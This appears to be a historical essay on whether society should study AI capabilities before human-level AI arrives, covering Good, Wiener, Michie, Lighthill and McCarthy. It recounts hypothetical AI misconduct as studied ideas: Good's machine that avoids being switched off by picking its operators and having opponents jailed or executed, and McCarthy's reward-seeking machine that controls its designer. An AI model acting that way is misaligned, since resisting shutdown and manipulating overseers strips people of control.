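# Whether society must understand machine capabilities before human-level AI arrives: the arguments of the early 1970s and their later tests

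## How the question arose, 1960 to 1973

In Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, "machine intelligence" was the usual name for artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that require intelligence in people. Some researchers expected this work to lead eventually to human-level AI, a machine that matches an adult human across intellectual tasks in general. From about 1970, a few of them asked what that prospect required of society. No such machine existed to examine, and nobody knew how to build one. But if society waited for one to appear, it might be too late to decide how to use and control it. This raised the question of whether the possibility of human-level AI meant society had to base those decisions on what people could find out beforehand.

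Some of the people who took up the question wanted to study the likely effects and prepare safeguards early. Others thought that policy could wait until researchers knew more. A third group was less concerned with future machines than with how existing computers were affecting people's values and their picture of themselves.

"Human-level" was a loose term then and still is. In 1972 Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, polled computer scientists about a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in Nature, reports the poll. The wording gave no test for that level, so two people could agree on a date and have different machines in mind.

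### Good and the intelligence explosion

One reason to think delay might be harmful came from I. J. Good, a statistician and a close friend of Michie's since they were codebreakers at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

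Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched how this might happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but one with that of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how they had built it, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" development to mean progress far faster than any science had ever seen. His guess for the date, "for what it is worth", was 1978. He also thought that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. His proposal is an early example of anticipatory control, which means deciding on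 safeguards, rules or institutions for a technology before its full capabilities exist.

The best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

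The argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one roughly as easy to find, or easier, which does not follow from the definition. If design problems get harder faster than the designers get better, the process slows down instead of exploding. Good partly conceded this in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely. The argument also concerns ultraintelligent machines, which are more capable than human-level ones, but a human-level machine that could design computers as well as its builders might be enough to start the process. If Good was right, there might be little time between a machine that people could study at leisure and one far beyond them. Experience with the early machines would then come too late to be of much use in governing the later ones.

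### What machines could do in 1972

Nothing in the laboratories came close to any of this. The most successful early program was Arthur Samuel's, which played checkers (draughts in Britain). Michie judged that it eventually reached the standard of a good county player, far above Samuel's own. This helped to discredit the saying that you only get out of a computer what you put in.

Michie described how such programs choose a move. The program looks ahead through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on, as far as is practicable. It scores each position at that depth for how promising it looks. It then works backwards, assuming that one player always picks the move with the highest score and the other the move with the lowest, until it has a value for each move it could make now. This rule had worked in many game-playing programs, but nobody had formally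 justified it. The scoring also relied on a good deal of human knowledge. Michie saw no shame in this, since people also use rough judgements of that kind to improve their understanding.

Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum developed DENDRAL to do chemists' work of identifying organic compounds from their mass spectra, the patterns that an instrument records when it breaks molecules into fragments. This is difficult because one chemical formula can allow many structures, 11,428,365 of them for one ether with twenty carbon atoms. DENDRAL kept lists of required and forbidden fragments and abandoned any partial structure that conflicted with them. It used the mass spectrum and a stored theory of chemical stability to cut the candidates for that ether to 22,366. A further measurement, which showed how many methyl groups the molecule had, reduced them to one. Michie judged that the program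 now did better than post-doctoral chemists on certain classes of compound.

At the Stanford Research Institute, a system called STRIPS planned the actions of a robot that pushed objects between rooms. One problem was to get a box into a particular room without ever leaving a wedge in the same room as a box. STRIPS described the rooms and objects in formal logic and searched for a sequence of actions to reach the goal. When a plan went wrong, it could try to repair it, and it stored successful plans to reuse their parts.

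These were real achievements, but the designers had described the important features of each setting in advance. Michie illustrated this limit with the computer on board the Apollo spacecraft, which could guide astronauts to the Moon and back because its world was simple and predictable, and programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. Going to the tobacconist and back was much harder for a machine because the stairs might be blocked, the front door might be locked, and there would be other people about.

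Michie had listed seven abilities for what he called an integrated cognitive system. It would form an internal picture of its surroundings, plan with that picture, check its surroundings as the plan required, recover from errors, cope with complicated and ill-structured settings, accept new goals, and revise its picture from its record of success and failure. By 1972 each ability existed in some experimental system. The last depends on inductive generalization, the drawing of general rules from particular cases, which Michie considered both the most central to intelligence and the least understood. He still thought that complete working models "at the most primitive level" were not very far off. He left for another occasion the question of how long it might take to bring them near human performance.

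Michie had a laboratory to defend, but his account is consistent with a less hopeful one by John McCarthy of Stanford University, who with Marvin Minsky had chosen the name "artificial intelligence". McCarthy thought the research had been "only moderately successful". In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he judged that the field was making solid progress faster than most social sciences but more slowly than many physical sciences. Researchers had no fully general way to represent knowledge in a computer, and had made only early progress on the meaning of ordinary language. Anyone trying to decide in 1972 how to control human-level AI could therefore learn rather little from existing machines such as DENDRAL, which could beat a chemist at one task but had no goals or abilities outside it.

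### Technology assessment

Studying a technology before its effects arrived was becoming respectable. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely social effects to aid public decisions, became a task of the United States legislature in 1972. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (U.S. Congress, 1972) declared it essential that the consequences of technological applications "be anticipated, understood, and considered" in making public policy. It created an Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress "early indications" of probable benefits and harms. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, would direct the Office together with a non-voting director. Congress authorised up to $5 million for the first two fiscal years.

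Legislators wanted foresight, but they also wanted expertise independent of the executive branch. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". In 1970, Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee that worked on the idea and later became the Office's first director, made the same point about independence.

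The Office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped its funding in 1995. Its reports generally took eighteen months or longer, and critics complained that legislators needed answers sooner, even for technologies that already existed. Human-level AI was harder to assess because Congress had asked for the impacts of existing or probable applications, and a machine that nobody knew how to build had none. The Act also barred the Office from running its own laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on what other people knew.

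### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

The House of Representatives passed the bill in February 1972 and the Senate in September. Between the two votes, from 11 to 15 June, a group of machine intelligence researchers met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their work. The fullest account is *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023) by the historian Rosamund Powell, who used the papers of the Rockefeller Foundation and of Michie. Powell records no link between the meeting and the bill.

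Michie organised the meeting, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it after almost two years of correspondence. To show what he had in mind, Michie sent the Foundation a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped him found the Edinburgh department. Gregory argued, among other things, that important effects can have unnoticed origins. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill. Gregory did not go to the meeting in Italy.

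The ten men who took part were Michie, McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Balfour came as a "lay assessor" and was the only one of the ten without a background in the field. Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist and Michie's wife, also attended, and he insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference. The villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives, and Green left her out of his outline of the discussions. Olson thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

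Accounts disagree about whether McCarthy took part and where he worked at the time. Margaret Boden, one of the few other writers to mention the meeting, wrote in 2016 that he refused to join because he thought it too soon to speculate, but Powell found him listed as an expert speaker in the Foundation's records. McCarthy did doubt beforehand that the meeting would be useful, which may be how the story of his refusal began. Powell places him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but that April he wrote to Michie on Stanford letterhead to say what position he would take. SIGART (1973), the newsletter of the main American association of AI researchers, also places him at Stanford.

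The subject shifted during the two years of planning. Michie's first title, "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", placed responsibility on the researchers. In April 1971 he described a meeting about threats, naming unemployment, damage to "the human intellectual self-image" and military dangers. By June 1972 the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and the group now had to consider good implications as well as bad ones.

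Green's outline of the discussions lists risks and benefits. People might lose freedom as decisions passed from them to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Autonomous networks that ran a city might disregard human values. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or give a democratic majority the means to tyrannise through better techniques of detection, persuasion and coercion. The group also feared cut-throat competition between countries. The possible benefits included a richer mental life for the ordinary citizen, computer aids for artists and writers, and an overwhelming contribution to science. The participants could not agree whether merging people with intelligent computer systems in "mixed societies" would be good or bad.

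Powell criticises the group for focusing narrowly on machines of human-comparable intelligence. The criticism fits some of the discussion, including a questionnaire on which Michie asked participants to date such machines and rate the risk of an eventual "take-over", but it fits the list of risks less well. In Michie's account, the group described how the industrial control systems of the day could develop into networks that would manage a city's telephones, traffic, police, banking and schools. These networks would be built on ordinary computing, and machine intelligence would later add planning and decision-taking. City dwellers could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled well before any machine matched a human being. The remedies the group discussed, such as auditing procedures for computer programs, could also be adopted before human-level AI arrived.

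All the participants signed a closing statement, which was more reserved than their discussion. They agreed that computer science and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences". They recommended no action, and held that machine intelligence needed more time to develop significantly. Michie told readers of Nature that the meeting was an early stage of a study "expected to occupy a number of years", although Balfour had told him privately that the others showed rather little support for continuing.

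### The Lighthill report

While Michie was planning the meeting, his own research was in trouble. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973) begins with the growing number of applications in the field to the Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, doubted that he could assemble a dispassionate panel of experts, so he asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who was new to the subject, for a personal review.

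Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. He approved in principle of advanced automation, and he saw promise in using computers to study the central nervous system. The third category was building robots, which he regarded as a bridge between the other two, worth supporting only so far as it helped them. He thought it had failed in that role, and he wondered whether men who built robots were compensating for their inability to give birth. McCarthy replied that the scheme left out the field's main scientific aim, which was to study how any solver, human or machine, can represent and solve problems. But he conceded that some researchers had published mistaken predictions about what computers would achieve and when.

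Edinburgh, which built robots, had the most to lose. In June 1973 The Times reported, in an article that SIGART reprinted, that the Council had not renewed Michie's main source of funding after financing him since 1963. Money from the Continent was keeping his team together, and he described the team as living "from hand to mouth". An article in Science, which SIGART also reprinted, attributed the cut only partly to Lighthill's criticisms. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was giving AI about $4.5 million a year and the National Science Foundation another $1.5 million. Many American researchers feared that budget-conscious officials would use the report to justify ending this funding altogether.

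Powell argues that this pressure shaped what happened at Villa Serbelloni. Michie knew by February 1972 that Lighthill was at work, and wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". After that, benefits were added to the programme, and the participants asked for time in their final statement. Powell calls their claim that it was "too early" disingenuous, for this reason and because they were quite ready to forecast. The timing is consistent with her charge but doesn't fully establish it. Lighthill's report is dated July 1972, a month after the meeting, so the participants were reacting at most to what they expected of it. Powell herself writes only that the report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities, and leaves each participant's balance of motives to further research.

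Researchers had a stake in how people discussed capabilities and dangers. A laboratory that needed grants had to persuade its funders that machines could already do a good deal and would soon do more. A warning about dangerous machines also implied this, since only a very capable machine could take anything over. But such a warning could lead to limits on the research, and a reader who shared Lighthill's doubts would take it as one more extravagant promise. For someone in Michie's position, the convenient view was that the field had a great future and that it was too soon to act on the risks. The view wasn't wrong just because it was convenient, and Balfour, who was at the table but had no laboratory to protect, had reached a similar one. He wrote to Michie that same June that he was not sure "the time is yet right to embark on any such exercise".

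## The case for studying and preparing early

Anyone who wanted to start a longer study early could have replied to Balfour that if people waited until they were sure, there might be too little time left for the study to be useful. This section reconstructs that reply from points that writers made between 1960 and 1973, mostly on separate occasions. The numbering and the links between the points are not theirs.

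1. A machine may act faster than people can understand and correct it, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Good added that it may also improve faster than they can respond.
2. People may come to depend on machines that they no longer fully understand or control, as Michie warned, and they may find that dependence hard to undo.
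3. It takes years to study the effects of such machines and to set up the means of controlling them. Michie allowed several years for the study alone.
4. People can usefully begin this work with the knowledge they already have, as Firschein, Fischler and colleagues tried to do in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973).

The work should therefore start before human-level AI arrives, even if its arrival is remote or unlikely. Good came closest to drawing this conclusion, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970).

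Waiting is safe only if people will have enough time to study and build institutions between the first clear signs of a dangerous capability and the point at which they can no longer control it. The first two premises give reasons to think this interval may be short, and the third is that the work takes a long time. The argument also needs the fourth premise, that people can learn something useful beforehand, because otherwise a short warning would give them no reason to study early.

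### Wiener on fast machines and slow operators

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His article in Science began as a lecture at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. Computers were spreading quickly through American industry at the time. Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) counts seven general-purpose digital machines in manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

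Wiener thought machines could go beyond some of their designers' limitations. He wanted to refute the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it is doing. Even if people could eventually understand everything a machine did, they might take far longer to understand it than the machine took to do it, so their criticism would come after the damage. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, though the car is not more intelligent than the driver. Wiener's argument did not depend on human-level AI, because a machine's speed was enough to create the danger.

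Wiener's main evidence was programs that learned to play checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the pieces won or lost and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the best total. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. It occasionally stops playing to work out which weights would have corresponded best to the games it won, then continues with those weights. Wiener wrote that after ten to twenty hours of learning, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and no longer had a working understanding of many of the steps the machine took to choose its moves.

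To prevent a disaster, an operator must be able to change the machine's course and must know that it needs changing. Wiener compared an operator who lacks this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no information from them about his position. The owner of a bottle factory who sets it for maximum output can have the same problem. He can stop production, but unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

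Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons in a nuclear war. Its builders would have to train it on a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire.

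Wiener wrote that the catastrophe would come nearer as machines improved, and that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better. Hong goes too far in summarizing Wiener as believing that machines already dominated people.

The bottle factory is a weak example, since a weekly count of the stock would have saved the owner. The war machine is a much better one because nobody can undo its first serious mistake. A checkers program can surprise its author too, but the author can study the game afterwards and change the program before the next one. Getting the purpose right is only one remedy. Builders can also make the machine pause before important steps, limit what it can do without approval, or attach an automatic cut-out that works as fast as the machine, like a fuse in a circuit.

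Wiener's conclusion also falls short of a case for starting early, because people have to settle a machine's purpose only before they put it to work, which may be long after it is built. A finished machine could stay in a laboratory for years while people tested it. Good's intelligence explosion would shorten those years if it happened, and so would rivalry between countries. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, posted a timeline of early arguments about those risks in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, under his forum name, lukeprog. The timeline quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that any limit on the information a government gave its machine would make the machine's advice worse, and that a nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the rest. A government that believed this would be unlikely to keep a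 finished machine in the laboratory for long.

Wiener gave a longer-range reason at the end of the article. Science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of the process he belongs to and can only partly check whether his work serves the ends he cares about. Wiener rejected the assumption that it is always better to use new powers sooner, and asked people to imagine as fully as they could where the new machines might lead. His argument supports early study but offers little guidance on how to do it.

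### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had become the standard example of a machine that outplayed its author, answered Wiener in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer also wrote. Samuel thought the only alternatives to this view were to believe in magic or to believe that human will is an illusion.

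Samuel was right that a program's behaviour comes from its instructions and its experience, as every move of his own program did. But Wiener's argument was about what programmers can foresee and correct, and a person can write every rule of a program without knowing what the rules will produce. If Samuel could have foreseen all his program's best moves, it would not have played so much better than he did. His remark about derived intentions is also consistent with Wiener's worry, because a machine that works out lesser aims from its main one may arrive at some that nobody considered.

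The magical agents in Wiener's examples also do just what people tell them. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener feared agents that follow incomplete instructions literally, and machines, as Samuel describes them, are agents of this kind.

Samuel had a better case against some of Wiener's other language. In 1949, in a passage that Vice quotes, Wiener called every degree of independence given to a machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". In 1960 he compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master. Both remarks suggest a machine with wishes of its own, and a checkers program gives little reason to expect one. The argument about speed and purpose does not depend on either remark.

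Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears about machines. In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) contrasted an earlier, calmer paper of Wiener's with the "almost paranoid obsession" of the later work and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He agreed with Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of the machine were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form.

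Two decades without a catastrophe count against anyone who expected one soon, but Wiener had given no date. Samuel also explained in the same comments why so little had happened. Most people in the early 1950s had failed to see how hard it would be to connect computers to the real world, and the difficulty of giving machines human-like vision had delayed the automatic factory. So fears about powerful learning machines had hardly been tested. If the failures of machines are the failures of people, as Samuel believed, people have even more reason to check their instructions before they start the machine.

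### Good's association

By 1970 Good wanted an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, which he predicted would arrive within a few decades. He proposed it in an article for the first volume of the International Journal of Environmental Studies, where he also sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He also had a scheme for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries.

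lukeprog quotes Good's reasoning at some length. Even if there was only a small chance of having such a machine soon, Good wrote, the repercussions for good or ill would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980, and said this was his main reason for raising the matter.

This is a statistician's argument that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh the certain but modest cost of an association, even if nobody knows when the machine will arrive. But it also depends on how much the association would reduce the loss, and the quoted passage expresses only a hope that it would. If ten years of discussion would have changed nothing, the association would not have been worth its cost, however large the possible loss. The argument also needs some reason to think the chance is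 more than negligible, or it would support an association for almost any catastrophe people can imagine. Good's reason was the intelligence explosion, so anyone who doubted that machines would keep finding improvements easily had less reason to join.

Good gave one example of what early discussion might reveal. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. In the passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good replied that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, suggesting well-paid older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

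The story assumes that the machine wants to stay switched on and that people let it advise them about its own operators. Society could easily forbid such advice in advance, without knowing how the machine would work, though a machine cleverer than its overseers might find a way round the rule. Still, the example shows that people could find a flaw in an obvious safeguard twenty or thirty years before they expected to need it.

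Good later became less sure that the thinking had to come first. lukeprog records that in 1982 Good observed that philosophers had worked for 2,500 years without coming close to solving their problems, and asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an ethical machine. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers. That would mean trusting a machine whose motivation nobody had settled, which he had warned against in 1970.

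Julius Lukasiewicz thought in 1974 that a merely intelligent person could probably not predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. If he was right, an association like Good's would have done better to study the machines that preceded such a device and the people who would build them.

### Remote machines and present influence

Unlike Good, Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of the Lockheed Research Laboratory and L. Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute did not rest their case on an extraordinary machine. In a paper for the 1973 international conference on AI, they granted that machines were still far from the complexity of human thought. But they argued that as computer applications became more sophisticated, and so more influential in human affairs, it was becoming more important to understand what machine intelligence could and could not do and how it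 might affect society.

On this view, the need for study grows as people rely more on computers, however far off human-level AI is. A bank can depend on a program far less intelligent than any of its clerks, so even a sceptic who thinks human-level AI is a century away could accept the argument.

Firschein and colleagues divided the field into areas and described hypothetical products that progress in each might bring. They then ran a Delphi study, which surveys experts in several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. The experts estimated when a prototype and a commercial version of each product would appear, and judged whether its applications and effects were possible and desirable. This replaced one unmanageable question about what intelligent machines would do to society with many smaller ones about particular products. Their ability to organise such a study in 1973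 gives some support to the fourth premise, but the premise also requires the answers to be useful.

The argument is a reason to study whatever machines are coming into use, with no special emphasis on human-level AI. Someone who cared only about existing computers and their effects could accept all of it.

### Michie's safeguards

At the end of his Nature article, Michie admitted that nobody had an objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop or what it would do to society. He could only record opinions, as he had in his poll, and list questions that better studies might take up.

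He was most concerned about the computer-run city that the group at Villa Serbelloni had discussed. He expected its planning and decision-making to grow out of work on robots for space and the oceans. People might come to depend on such a system without anyone having decided to hand the city over to it.

Michie suggested several counter-measures, including auditing procedures for computer programs. He did not describe the procedures or say who would carry them out or what would happen to a program that failed. The comparison is presumably with a company's accounts, which someone other than the bookkeeper checks.

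He also wanted research on "program-understanding programs", software that could work out what other software was doing, and on similar tools for whole systems. Such software could partly solve the problem of speed that Wiener raised, since it might follow a fast machine closely enough to warn the slower human operators in time. But the operators would have to trust this second program, and somebody would have to check it too. It would help most if it were much simpler than the system it explained.

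Michie looked forward to programs that would teach people to use intelligent systems. Users who understood a system would be less helpless when it went wrong.

Auditors could have started on existing programs in 1973. The other proposals were research projects in machine intelligence, so part of Michie's answer to the dangers of his field was to do more research in it. That suited Michie, whose grants were at risk, but it is hard to see who else could have built such tools.

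Michie weighed the dangers against possible benefits. Automated factories might bring back the variety and one-off work of the craftsman after a long period in which mechanised production had made designs uniform. Hobbyists might build their own houses or publish their own writing, and computer teaching might help older people learn new skills. Anyone deciding how to control the technology would need to know what benefits the controls might prevent.

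Michie expected technical progress during the years of study to put it on "a firmer basis". This concedes to people who preferred to wait that later studies will be better informed than early ones, but Michie wanted the study to run alongside the research and improve with it. His article gives the example of an autonomous vehicle for exploring Mars, which researchers thought would first require a ten-year programme of work on machine intelligence. A social study begun in the same year as the programme could have reported before the vehicle was ready, while one begun only when the vehicle was finished would have reported some years too late to affect the design.

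### Studying, regulating and stopping

None of these writers called for a halt to research. The novelist Samuel Butler had gone further in 1863, when, as lukeprog quotes him, he wanted "war to the death" against every machine. Good, at the other extreme, wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine early but also asked for an association on its dangers, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two. Wiener came closest to urging restraint, but he asked people only to think hard before using new powers, not to give them up.

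The premises of the early 1970s arguments support a duty to study machine capabilities before human-level AI arrives. Some real chance of a grave outcome and a reasonable hope of learning something about it are enough to justify that duty. Study requires few resources compared with the stakes, and people can stop if it proves unproductive.

A duty to regulate is harder to establish. Regulators have to know which machines or uses to restrict, be able to tell when someone has broken the rules, and have reason to think the rules will do more good than harm. In 1973 nobody knew these things about human-level AI, because nobody could say what such a machine would be like. Anyone arguing that research should stop would also have to show that no milder safeguard would work and, if Cade was right about rivalry between nations, that other countries would stop too. A government could, however, have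 required audits of a city's computer programs without taking a view on human-level AI.

In practice study and regulation are harder to separate, because a study has no effect if nobody is ready to act on it. Before any regulation, people could draft audit procedures, train auditors and agree on who would decide what to do with the findings. Rules could then follow quickly if evidence of danger appeared. The four premises support such preparation as well as study.

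Preparation may carry its own risks. A tool that can understand programs might help people or machines write better ones. Michie's safeguard could then have hastened the improvement that Good expected.

### The reception

Michie got neither the longer study nor a second conference, though he tried for both.

Hong reports that Wiener's popular book *God and Golem* was widely read and reviewed in the 1960s. Yet *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, calls his warning about the machine's purpose "to date largely disregarded", and names the computer scientist Stuart Russell as someone who has taken up his ideas. The paper slightly misquotes the warning by leaving out the word "efficiently", so the warning seems to cover only machines that nobody can interfere with at all. Wiener's wording also covers machines that people can interfere with, but too late or too clumsily to do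 any good.

The work of Good and Michie resurfaced in the 2010s among people concerned about the risks of AI. In March 2012, lukeprog posted the timeline on the discussion forum LessWrong, and one of its longest entries was on Good's 1970 paper. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, hosts copies of the timeline and of a library page for the paper by Firschein and colleagues. The page, printed in May 2016, showed a single citation in 43 years. Such counts miss much of the older literature, but the paper clearly had no large following. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, hosts a copy of Michie's article containing the poll. The copies show that somebody collected these texts, but not much about what anyone did with them.

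The comments under the timeline are better evidence. A reader, Wei Dai, doubted that the post had been worth the time, because it did not seem to help with deciding what to do now. lukeprog answered that the history showed how many people had developed these ideas, and could help estimate how often people reach such conclusions independently. He had also thought there was a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that was new to him, but reported that he had found none.

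## The case for waiting until more is known

McCarthy shared Good's view of how capable machines would become, but he saw no hurry to decide what to do about them. On 21 April 1972 he wrote to Michie with eleven numbered points setting out the position he would take at Villa Serbelloni. The ninth was that policy on AI of human level or better "can wait till we know more about it".

His first reason was that by the time researchers understood AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the consequences of the various policies for using it. His second was that once they had an intelligent system, one of the first things to ask it would be what those consequences were. Either reason could hold without the other, since researchers might learn enough while building the machine to need no advice from it, or learn little and still get good advice.

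Powell says McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate", a phrase she takes from Boden's 2016 book. McCarthy himself claimed only that policy could wait. He speculated freely in the letter, even about whether humanity would want to occupy the whole galaxy.

McCarthy was relaxed about waiting because he expected AI to be fairly easy to control. A machine would want freedom or power only if someone deliberately programmed the complexity of human motives into it. He thought it "easier and better" to program machines to tell people how to achieve their goals within given constraints. People would still make the decisions, and adequate safeguards would let them understand the consequences of following a computer's advice. He thought the largest unknown was how AI would affect people's own motivation. He ended by doubting that the conference would be very useful, saying "We may just waste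 each other's time."

### The drafts of 1973 to 1975

McCarthy went further a year later in a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), which he wrote for a meeting while the American defence research agency's support for AI was in question. He argued that people could prevent AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to. He thought AI was less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology, because nobody would gain from an uncontrollable AI, even in a war. The main danger he saw was that "the bad guys" would use AI successfully in some conflict. But he wrote that there was "little that can or should be done about this now", because the technology for controlling AI should be based on a better understanding of how intelligence works.

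The letter said that decisions about using AI could wait, while the memorandum said that work on the means of control had to wait too. McCarthy was partly right, because a safeguard based on a wrong guess about the machine will probably fail. But some safeguards, such as Michie's audits of computer programs, do not require a theory of intelligence.

In May 1974 McCarthy drafted an article on AI for general readers, in which he compared the whole discussion to writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch rabbits. He also repeated that a very intelligent program should first work out the consequences of the policies for its use.

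He revised the memorandum in April 1975 under the same title, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975). In 1973 he had written that the evidence for machines of human ability had not changed "appreciably" in twenty years. In the revision he wrote that it had not changed "a great deal", and added that researchers had had considerable success in programming the mechanisms they understood. He also changed "high intelligence" to "high general intelligence" in his statement that nobody could plan a project to produce it by a given date. He added a seventh point, that several specialised applications were close enough to develop at a reasonable cost.

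McCarthy had become slightly more hopeful about what machines could do, but he left the passage on control unchanged. He did not say how much understanding would be enough for work on control to begin. Anyone who argues for waiting needs to say in advance what would end the wait. Otherwise they can keep making the same argument while machines improve.

### Whether the builders will understand what they build

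McCarthy's first reason for waiting is hard to reconcile with two of his own predictions. He told Michie that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred, because researchers had not yet made some of the fundamental discoveries and had probably not even identified the fundamental problems. They would lose nothing by waiting if it took five hundred years, but if it took five, the two-year study that Michie proposed after the meeting, according to Powell, would have left at most three years to act on its results. The missing discoveries, once made, might have served as a warning that human-level AI was near, but McCarthy thought the field might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's, which would come with little notice.

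McCarthy also predicted that a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer". This would leave people about as little time as Good's intelligence explosion, but it would require only faster computers with bigger memories rather than machines skilled at designing other machines.

McCarthy could still be right if people learned what they needed to know before they finished the machine. He assumed they would, because he expected researchers to work out what intelligence was and then program computers accordingly. They would then know roughly what a machine could do before they ran it, just as an engineer who designs a bridge from a theory of loads knows roughly what it will carry before anyone drives over it.

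McCarthy admitted that a lot depended on this. The alternative was to build a system that improved itself in ways people did not understand, which he thought might be dangerous without precautions. A machine programmed to get one of its designers to press a reward button "may find it easier to do this by controlling him" than by pleasing him. McCarthy dismissed the danger for the time being because existing efforts of this kind were too primitive.

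McCarthy's case for waiting therefore held only while researchers were building AI through understanding, or while the other methods remained primitive. Somebody would have to keep checking what those other methods could do, so even his position required some study of machine capabilities before human-level AI arrived.

As Powell points out, researchers later largely abandoned symbolic AI, in which people write down the machine's knowledge and rules, in favour of neural networks. A neural network contains many adjustable values, which a training procedure changes little by little to improve the results. Engineers choose the procedure, the examples and the measure of success, but they do not write the rules that the trained network ends up following. Samuel had not chosen the final weights in his checkers program either, but unlike the values in a neural network, each weight belonged to a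 factor he had picked himself, such as the number of pieces.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have had some success in supplying the missing understanding. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a practical use of this finding, in training methods that edit the direction to make models better at resisting people who try to trick them into harmful answers.

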